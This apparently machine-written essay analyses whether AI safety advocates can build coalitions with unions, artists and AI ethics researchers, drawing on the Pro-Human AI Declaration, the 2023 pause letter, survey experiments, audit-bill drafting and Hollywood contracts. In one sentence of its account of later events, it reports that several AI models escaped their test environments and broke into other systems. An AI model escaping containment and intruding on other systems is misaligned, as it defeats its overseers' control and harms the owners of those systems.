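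AI safety kept a prominent place in the text. The first of the five headings, "Keeping Humans in Charge", has seven principles, and most of them concern AI that people might be unable to control. Besides the prohibition on superintelligence, they include an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown. Other causes had not captured the coalition when its members wrote the text, probably partly because the institute was the organiser.

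Several other principles are specific enough for a legislator to start drafting a bill. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and make companies test chatbots for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. It would also create criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

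Other principles commit nobody to much. They require AI to be "trustworthy", its benefits to be "shared broadly", and companies not to have "undue influence" over their regulators. A union might think that broad sharing requires higher wages, while a libertarian might think cheap products achieve it. Even the superintelligence principle, one of the most demanding in the text, doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or how strong public support would have to be. This vagueness does solve one of the problems Leicht raises, because a principle with no technical threshold won't go out of date when the technology changes. But someone still has to choose a threshold before the principle can become law.

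Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses the term "conflationary alliance" for people who unite around a word because they haven't noticed that they mean different things by it. His *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023) describes about thirty long conversations in which he asked people what they meant by "consciousness". He recalled 17 different answers, ranging from the ability to reflect on one's own thoughts to simply being awake. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised, but nearly all of them agreed that consciousness was valuable. An alliance like this gains members as its word takes on more meanings. Its members tend to resist defining the word clearly, because a definition would split them into factions.

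The evidence for this is weak. Critch took few notes, chose people already interested in the subject and reported their answers from memory, and some readers criticised his method. He also listed "safety" and "alignment" as words that might work the same way but didn't argue the point. Still, the idea helps separate two kinds of agreement in the declaration. A parent and an AI researcher who want the same off-switch for different reasons will stay allied when a bill is drafted, but they may split over its wording if they both want "trustworthy" AI and have different rules in mind.

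Signatories also didn't have to agree fully. The January version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says only that they "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so the AFL-CIO's reservation was less unusual than it looked. The Project Liberty Institute, a technology-policy group, signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Laws on those two subjects would be among the most expensive for companies.

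The count of 313 organisations needs similar caution. An earlier list of signatories on the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) page includes the largest unions and church groups, but also a travel website, a sports-photography site and several organisations that appear twice. It also includes many groups already working on AI safety, such as PauseAI, ControlAI, the Seismic Foundation and the Alliance for Secure AI. Encode, which Leicht offers as a model of narrow campaigning, also signed, and evidently saw no conflict in joining a broad statement.

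The institute's poll shows how a broad message can attract more people than the safety demand it includes. Given two overall approaches, 80% of respondents preferred one that kept humans in charge, protected children and privacy, and held companies accountable, while only 10% preferred fast development with light regulation. Trump voters chose the first approach by 73% to 14%. Support for prohibiting superintelligence was 69%, tied with preventing AI monopolies for the lowest figure in the institute's summary. The comparison between 80% and 69% is rough because the questions had different formats. The first approach was also easy to agree with because it combined protections for children and privacy with accountability and mentioned no drawbacks.

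### What has followed

The Future of Life Institute supported the declaration with an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Within a week of the launch, it also announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies. Governor Ron DeSantis had directed them to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The partnership is a practical result with a Republican governor, but it addresses chatbots, not the control of more advanced systems.

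In April, the institute's head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck were fighting for the same thing. On September 15, the institute brought nearly 300 people to Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly", where Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign that the two agreed on how to regulate it. Sanders hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI development. Bannon, who told the audience "We're not doomers", wanted to restrict any exchange of chips, technology or knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

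Each man can defend his position as keeping humans in control of AI, but it would be hard to put both positions into one law. A treaty to pause development would need a way for each country to check on the other, which would probably involve the kind of exchange Bannon wants to stop.

Two Texas congressmen at the event were closer in tone but also had different concerns. According to The National's *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?* (2026), the Democrat Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, while the Republican Chip Roy talked about unemployment, the dignity of work and God giving humans dominion over the planet. Before the assembly, Megan Garcia, one of the parents who had opposed the moratorium, told Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Large bills with something for everybody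 depend on such trades, so her refusal matters to anyone planning one.

Politicians moved toward stronger measures around this time. Sanders said he and Casar would introduce their ban on superintelligence the following week. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. But the coalition can't claim much of the credit, because executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed a slower pace only days earlier, after several AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other systems. Trump, however, called the warnings a "hoax" that week.

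A more permanent body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, also began work on September 15. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) describes members from technology, policy, research, investment, philanthropy and movement-building. It doesn't mention unions or churches among them, though these gave the declaration much of its range. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, design safer AI systems, test political messages, build demand for better products and help countries other than the United States and China form a common strategy. These plans may prove useful, but they are mostly work for professionals and don't give voters a demand to put to candidates.

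The clearest joint demand has come from a much smaller group. Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued five AI companies in San Francisco, asking a court to stop them from developing and releasing new models. The first three had signed the declaration. The four groups argue that building systems with catastrophic risks is a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. Heat Initiative joined because of the harm chatbots and AI-generated images have already done to children, but it is asking for a freeze on frontier AI, as McCoy and Sherman hope such partners will. The groups are also an issue-specific coalition, with a single request.

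### Guilt by association

A movement's more extreme groups can help its moderates by making them look reasonable, or harm them by making the whole cause look dangerous. This is called the radical flank effect. Leicht reads the research as showing that vocal activists can help moderates as long as the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts that AI safety groups could get the public to see them that way, because most people know little about the field and its organisations share donors. Many people already connect AI safety with Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who funded some work in the field and was later convicted of fraud.

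A far more serious test came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within 48 hours, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to the man.

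Transformer's account doesn't mention any legislator or donor who abandoned AI safety afterwards, and on social media many people outside the field applauded the attack. Those comments are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, and a legislator could quietly stop taking meetings without leaving a record. But even if the attack did some damage, senators, union leaders and clergy still agreed to appear at the institute's assembly five months later.

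The attack also gives little support to the case against a broad coalition. The suspect's writings were about extinction, the field's own central concern, so a narrow AI safety movement would have faced the same association. Unions and churches had more reason to worry about being linked to AI safety advocates than the advocates had to worry about being linked to them. Transformer suggests that a broader movement might reduce the danger by giving frightened people something useful to do. It points out that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence we might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show what one isolated person would have done.

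A moderate group can distance itself from an employee's statements, as the Center for AI Safety did with Sherman. The center, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and "burn them down." Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that an informed public would want to shut AI development down. His organisation later signed the declaration, and a coalition with hundreds of signatories has no comparable way to dismiss a member.

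Partners can also bring reputations that other partners dislike. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First began as a nonpartisan group and recruited Amy Kremer to reach conservatives. She became its chair in April 2026. Kremer is an experienced organiser from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, but she denied the results of the 2020 election and helped obtain the permit for the rally before the January 6 attack on the Capitol. She did not take part in the attack. McCoy has to recruit the left to an organisation that Kremer chairs.

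Her appointment didn't protect the group from attacks from the right either. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called Humans First a fake grassroots movement built by effective altruists. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that uses quantitative reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and it supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. The article is openly hostile, and its account of the group's origins is an unproven accusation. But it closely resembles the attack Leicht predicted, and it cites the names of Bannon and Beck on the declaration as evidence of the disguise.

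## Can AI safety and AI ethics advocates work together?

Many AI ethics advocates understand the technology, distrust the companies building it and already want outside audits and public disclosure, which should make them easy partners for AI safety advocates. But the two groups have argued for years over which dangers deserve attention, and in 2023 the argument became public and bitter.

### What each side says

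Ethics advocates say that talk of extinction is a distraction. Newspapers, donors and legislators have limited time, and spending it on a hypothetical superintelligence leaves less for people denied jobs by a faulty algorithm. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice", because people already harmed by AI have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative risk.

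Many ethics advocates also distrust the effective altruists and technology donors behind the warnings. They object to longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority, which some AI safety arguments rely on. On this view, if trillions of people might live one day, a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can seem more valuable than ending an injustice now. Critics add that warnings about all-powerful AI benefit the companies selling it.

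AI safety advocates answer that rules designed for present harms may not prevent a catastrophe. A company could remove all racial bias from a model that also helps terrorists design a virus. Regulators can improve the rules for a hiring program after the first complaints, but waiting for a failure won't work if the first one kills millions of people.

Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, from an engineering point of view, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to translate into changes to how a company trains a model. Many ethics advocates would agree but not consider this a fault. They think the problem often lies in the institution using the model, such as a police force with a history of discrimination, and that changing the software won't fix the institution.

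### How the split became public

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By May 5, the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher.

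A letter about "powerful digital minds" cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" for support, as the first source in its footnotes. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. The letter used their work although the four had warned against language that makes software sound like a being with a mind.

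They replied on March 31 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In their view, the real dangers were companies exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media spreading, and power concentrating in a few hands. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' output.

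The four also objected to a footnote in which the institute had listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic" effects that society had managed to pause. They pointed out that eugenics has done real harm since the 19th century and continues today.

The institute's funding didn't help cooperation either. The Musk Foundation was its largest listed donor in 2021, giving about $4.2 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have."

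DAIR's charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms was a little unfair. The letter raised propaganda and job losses and asked for legal liability when AI causes harm, but it didn't mention discrimination or the workers behind AI systems. After the letter had received wide news coverage, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) did mention discrimination and harm to labor, and called present and future dangers "not mutually exclusive challenges".

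Two months later, a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis (Goudarzi, 2023). Their signatures were more evidence for anyone who already suspected that talk of extinction served the companies. In June, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a response to that editorial, recalls that a *Washington Post* article the following week quoted critics who thought such claims sounded more like religion than research.

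### Does talk of extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of the ethics advocates' claim in three online survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

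| Change after reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

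The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The drop of 0.42 points in the second study is the best evidence for the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many would probably produce a few effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Chance is the most likely explanation, though the second study was the only one with British participants, who may have reacted differently.

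Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a poor approximation of months of news coverage. And because participants rated each danger on its own scale, they could call everything serious without having to prioritize. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on a forum popular with AI safety advocates, treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. They are good evidence that a reader can hold both worries, but foundations and committees can't spend the same money or hours on both dangers.

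The evidence on money and legislative time is thin, but it doesn't show ethics groups losing out in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to DAIR. President Biden's executive order that autumn dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November fits the complaint better, since three of its four discussions of risk were about dangers related to catastrophe. Nobody knows what donors and officials would have done without the pause letter.

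Since then, ethics advocates have had more powerful opponents than AI safety advocates, as the fight over Colorado's AI act showed.

### How separate are the two fields?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped who had written with whom. Among people with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The links between the fields also depended on very few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

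More hopefully, they classed 51% of those authors as "mixed" because their papers used terms from both fields. Keywords are a crude guide to what researchers study, but many apparently take an interest in both subjects while working mostly within their own community. The study also left out preprints, where much AI safety research first appears.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what AI safety and AI ethics researchers write about each other's fields. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, many of them from laboratories' websites. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

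The two researchers classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Another 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 tried to combine them on a shared problem, and only 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, though only 1.5% of them did. The scores are somewhat subjective. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the model only moderately, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

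Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but that seems too strong for many of these papers. Someone measuring bias in mortgage decisions has little reason to mention superintelligence. Despite the public quarrel, then, researchers in the two fields seem more disconnected than hostile.

Of the 59 papers bridging AI safety and AI ethics, about three in ten dealt with moral reasoning, often by using a safety technique to ask whose values an AI system should follow. None dealt with making models robust against attack, a major subject in AI safety. People in both fields also worry about secretive developers, unreliable tests and weak regulation, and a coalition could accomplish more by working on these concerns than on moral philosophy.

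### Agreeing without the same reasons

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that part of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety advocates comes from labeling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term". These labels mix up four separate choices: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones, immediate effects or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and extreme harms or harms of every size.

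These choices can combine in unexpected ways. An unfair lending program uses existing technology but could deepen inequality for generations, so it is near-term in one sense and long-term in another. Confusing the choices also leads people to answer arguments nobody made. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument hadn't depended on when it would arrive.

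Better labels can clear up that kind of misunderstanding, but they wouldn't have prevented the fight over the pause letter. Mitchell and her co-authors knew what the institute feared. Their objections were about who was paying, who had a say and who was already suffering, and none of the four choices covers money or trust.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested setting aside the deeper disagreement. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law, where judges or legislators may settle on a result without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon.

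Stix and Maas proposed four areas where AI safety and AI ethics advocates could try working together: norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI disinformation, and rules against systems that manipulate or control citizens. On research norms, for example, one person may fear new kinds of fraud and another may fear that open publication will eventually spread dangerous AI, but both can support the same precautions.

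They acknowledged that this kind of agreement has drawbacks. It can collapse when circumstances change, because its members never worked out its limits. It can also cut short a conversation that might have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome is agreement on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", that hides the dispute and doesn't lead to any law. Some of the principles in the Pro-Human AI Declaration have that problem.

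Stix and Maas also assumed that experts have more influence as a united front, and that public quarrels lead officials to see them as just another set of interest groups. Leicht's plan for separate organisations that sometimes disagree in public rests on nearly the opposite view. An issue-specific coalition can satisfy both views, since its members only have to agree on one measure.

Some AI safety advocates want a much closer alliance because, like McCoy, they trace both kinds of harm to a few unaccountable companies. If AI is less capable than its makers claim, they argue, hype lets those companies put unreliable systems in charge of important decisions, and if it is close to superintelligence, the research itself is reckless. Either way, the remedy is to restrain the companies, which the two groups can work on before they settle their disagreement about extinction.

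This is a good reason to campaign together, but it is less help in deciding what the law should say. A rule that makes companies pay for biased decisions restrains them without making a dangerous model any less likely. Coalition members will argue about extinction again as soon as they have to choose between that rule and a limit on training.

### Drafting a law on audits

Mandatory audits are a good test of whether the two groups can work together because both already want them, though they have different kinds of audits in mind. The pause letter called for a "robust auditing and certification ecosystem", and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a large body of ethics research on auditing.

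Suppose a bank's AI screens loan applications from 1,000 creditworthy women and 1,000 creditworthy men, and rejects 300 of the women but only 150 of the men. An ethics auditor would report a serious failure, but a safety auditor might find nothing wrong because the program can only score loans. Now suppose a frontier model treats men and women identically but gives anyone who asks a working plan to attack a power grid. The ethics auditor could pass it, but the safety auditor would want to stop its release.

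If each group wrote its own bill, the drafts might look like this:

| Question | Ethics draft | Safety draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit? | Organisations using AI in hiring, lending, housing or policing | Developers of the most capable models |
| When? | Regularly, once the system is in use | Before release, and during training and internal use |
| What do auditors examine? | Errors affecting different groups, sources of data, working conditions | Weapons and hacking abilities, security, loss of human control |
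| Whom do they consult? | People whom the system affects | Specialists in security, biology and machine learning |
| Who reads the results? | The public | Regulators, with a summary for the public |
| What follows a failure? | Corrections, compensation and a right to appeal | A delay or a ban on release |

The drafts could share rules about auditors. Neither group wants a company to hire a friendly auditor, show it selected records and publish only the favorable findings. Both could support a ban on financial ties between auditor and company, a right to inspect records and interview staff, protection for whistleblowers, and penalties for misleading an auditor. These rules would work for both a bank's loan program and a frontier model.

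Audits would have to test for each group's concerns separately. A bill that required only "independent AI audits" would satisfy both groups at first, but a company could then choose the cheapest test and claim to have complied. It would be safer for the bill to set out two lists of required tests, each with its own staff and budget, so that a backlog of complaints about hiring software couldn't delay the inspection of a dangerous model, or vice versa.

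The two groups would find it harder to agree on what to publish. DAIR wants companies to disclose training data and model designs, while many AI safety advocates worry that technical details could help someone copy or misuse a powerful system. If an auditor finds a question that gets a model to explain how to make a virus, publishing the question would be dangerous. But a company could use that danger as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. One compromise would be to publish every failure and its general type immediately, and let a regulator, instead of the company, decide which details stay secret.

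The two groups could also end up on different sides of a federal deal like the original FRONTIER Act, which would have required ethics groups to give up little. AI safety advocates could more fairly ask for ethics groups' help if they had already spent time defending audits of loan and hiring programs in the states.

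## Do unions and artists want the same rules as AI safety advocates?

Unions mostly want rules for employers, whereas AI safety advocates want rules for the companies that build the most capable models. If a warehouse must have a person review every dismissal its software recommends, its workers' jobs are more secure, but no AI developer has to train or test a model differently. Artists object more directly to developers, who train models on their work. But they usually want developers to get their consent and pay them, and a developer can do both and still build a dangerous model.

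### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO launched its "Workers First Initiative on AI" in October 2025. Its unions represent nearly 15 million Americans, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The federation doesn't oppose AI, but its statement of principles, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asks employers to negotiate with unions before introducing it, warn workers before cutting jobs, and support and retrain people who lose them. Workers would learn what data their employer collects about them and could appeal automated decisions about pay, schedules or discipline. They could also overrule an AI system without punishment, especially where lives are at stake, such as when a nurse thinks the software has the wrong dose.

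Some of the federation's demands do apply to AI developers. It wants large financial penalties for AI companies whose systems harm workers or the public, and protection for people who report misuse.

| Union demand | Who would have to comply | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over new technology | Employers | Slower sales at most |
| Human review of firing and discipline | Employers | None on training or release |
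| Notice of layoffs caused by automation | Employers | None on training or release |
| Human operators in driverless trucks | Vehicle companies | None on general-purpose models |
| Testing before and during use | Employers and their suppliers | Depends on whether tests cover dangerous abilities |
| Consent and payment for training data | Developers | Higher costs, possibly delay |
| Liability for harm to the public | Developers and employers | A direct reason for caution |
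| Whistleblower protection | All employers, including developers | Staff can report dangerous practices |

Liability is probably the most valuable of these to AI safety advocates, though it deters ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. A company that causes a million deaths can't pay for them, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Testing is less certain to be useful to them, because a hospital could check thoroughly that its scheduling software treats staff fairly without learning whether the underlying model can help a terrorist.

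Safety groups have already supported labor's agenda. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation as signatories to a letter, alongside the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and the western branch of the Writers Guild. The Future of Life Institute signed after the organisers had delivered it. The letter concerns discrimination, surveillance and lost income at work and doesn't mention human extinction. Several unions had backed the Pro-Human declaration that spring, so support has gone both ways.

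The letter also asks Congress to make federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", which would protect state rules on both workplaces and frontier models. Both groups share this interest, but a bill like the original FRONTIER Act could split them because it would not override state workplace rules. Not all unions want AI to slow down either, since construction unions want data centers built.

### Human drivers and human managers

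The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, want a trained person in every heavy self-driving vehicle. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2023 with votes from both parties, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after lobbying by the industry, California Globe reports. The union tried again in 2024 with a nearly identical bill, covering trucks over 10,000 pounds.

Something similar happened in Colorado, where Governor Jared Polis vetoed a 2025 bill that required a licensed driver on board self-driving trucks, warning that it could delay technology that might make roads safer. Supporters then tried to bypass him with a bill asking voters to ban self-driving trucks over 26,000 pounds. It died in the House, according to Land Line's *Autonomous trucks spark state-by-state fight over safety and jobs* (2026).

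The union has done much better at stopping its opponents' bills than at passing its own. From January to May 2026, labor groups linked to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO blocked proposals favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). They cited lost jobs, road safety and local control, so even legislators unconcerned about truckers' wages had a reason to vote no. Blocking a law was also easier than passing one in the case of the 2025 moratorium.

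In August 2026, the California Teamsters sued several state agencies over new rules for driverless trucks (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*). The R Street Institute called the suit obstruction by a union that had adapted to earlier inventions (*Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it*, 2026). AI safety advocates who join such campaigns should expect the same charge, and would find it harder to answer because many of them openly like most new technology.

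Another Teamsters-backed bill resembles AI safety proposals more closely. AB 33, which the California Assembly passed in June 2025, would keep human operators in driverless delivery vehicles while the state collects data on the vehicles. Legislators would review the safety record before companies could make deliveries without a person on board, according to the Office of Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry (2025). AI safety advocates similarly want frontier model companies to report failures and prove that a system is safe before giving it more autonomy.

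A rule requiring a human operator is harder to carry over from trucks to AI agents. A driver can see a truck drifting out of its lane and brake, but someone supervising thousands of AI agents that write code faster than anyone can read it may have no comparable chance to intervene. Requiring a driver in every truck also does nothing to slow the training of a general-purpose model.

California's new rules on dismissal also require human oversight of software. Newsom vetoed a broader "No Robo Bosses Act" in 2025, complaining that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. The state's labor federation sponsored a narrower version, SB 947, which covers only the discipline and dismissal of employees. The earlier bill had also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The Senate passed SB 947 by 28 votes to 10, according to the Office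 of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

From July 2027, an employer in California may not fire or discipline someone solely because an automated system recommends it. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel records. Suppose software recommends firing a warehouse worker for long periods of inactivity. If the manager finds in the shift records that the software counted medical breaks as idleness, the company can't use the recommendation.

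A companion law, SB 951, still lets companies replace workers with machines, but they must disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. The notice must give the number of workers affected, the tasks the company is automating and the kind of technology involved, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The state will publish summaries, which could give campaigners better evidence about job losses.

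SB 947 is also rather weak on enforcement. A violation may cost an employer $500, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), and workers can't sue under the law on their own. Some union contracts can waive the law if they provide certain protections instead, which gives unions something to bargain with.

AI safety advocates had a similar experience with Newsom. After he vetoed SB 1047, they got SB 53, which EPIC describes as a "pared down version" without several of the earlier bill's testing and safety requirements. Both movements could call the smaller law a first step, but neither can count on Newsom's successor to go further.

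### What the Hollywood strikes won

Hollywood's writers got limits on AI from their employers in 2023, well before California passed SB 947. They went on strike on May 2 and reached a tentative agreement on September 24, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The Writers Guild had first asked the studios not to use AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios offered an annual meeting about technology, Vice reported.

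The final contract fell between these positions. According to Writers Guild of America East's *Artificial Intelligence*, studios can't make a writer use AI, and they must tell a writer if any material they provide was generated by AI. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. The guild also kept the right to argue that training AI on its members' scripts breaks the contract or the law, so the two sides left that question open.

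The contract still lets studios generate scripts with AI, but it removes much of the financial reason to do so. Without it, a studio might have generated a screenplay, hired a writer to repair it, and paid only the lower fee for a rewrite. Under the contract, AI can't be a writer, so the person who repairs the script counts as its first writer and gets the corresponding pay and credit.

Writers could get this from a contract because the studios needed them. Every week without scripts cost the companies money, whereas a legislature loses nothing by leaving an AI bill until next year. The guild also had to reach agreement with only one opponent, an alliance that bargains for all the major studios. A statute would have needed approval from two chambers and a governor, and industries unrelated to film could have lobbied over every clause. But the contract protected only people who work for those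 studios, and it put no duties on OpenAI or any other developer.

AI safety advocates can't strike against a frontier developer, but they could copy the writers' attention to incentives. A rule that makes a risky release unprofitable may be easier to enforce than one that forbids it.

The unions' 2026 contracts were less ambitious about AI. The writers' main concern was their health plan, which had lost $122 million in two years. Studios now have to notify the guild when they license scripts to train commercial AI, and the guild can ask to discuss payment, but the contract sets no price, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). A union with a failing health fund will understandably bargain over that first, and AI safety advocates who want its help will face the same priorities.

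The actors' union got more. Producers say they won't cast a synthetic performer (an AI-generated character not based on a particular actor) in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* notes that the two sides didn't define the phrase, so how much the rule limits producers will depend on the first few disputes. The contract also forbids studios from using a digital copy of a performer to replace them during a strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026).

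The strike clause may matter most in the long run, because it protects the actors' ability to win anything else. Strikes work as long as employers need the strikers, and they need them less each year as AI improves. Unions therefore have reason to care how capable AI becomes, even if their published demands mostly concern how employers use it. Both new contracts also last four years instead of the usual three, which is a long time to keep the same rules for a technology that changes this fast.

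### Would paying artists make AI safer?

Artists want control over their work and their likeness. Laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act protect their likeness, and the actors' union also supported two California laws on digital replicas, AB 2602 and AB 1836. These laws limit what people may do with a model's output but don't address the model's more dangerous abilities. They can still help AI safety advocates politically, as when Senator Blackburn's wish to protect musicians helped defeat the moratorium.

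Copyright claims go further because they concern training itself. In November 2025, the Writers Guild of America East joined other groups in a brief supporting a court decision against Ross Intelligence. The court had rejected the company's claim that fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted material without permission, covered its AI training. The guild has also endorsed two federal disclosure bills. One would make developers list the copyrighted works they used in training. The other, the TRAIN Act, would let rights holders demand a developer's training records if they believed in good faith that it had copied their work. If the developer refused, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

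There is a reasonable argument that such rules would reduce catastrophic risk. Developers who had to license everything they trained on would spend more, move more slowly, and have to keep proper records of what went into a model. A safety auditor could use the same records to check whether a developer had trained on, say, detailed papers about making viruses more infectious. A court might also order a company to stop using a model built on stolen work, a stronger power than most safety bills contain.

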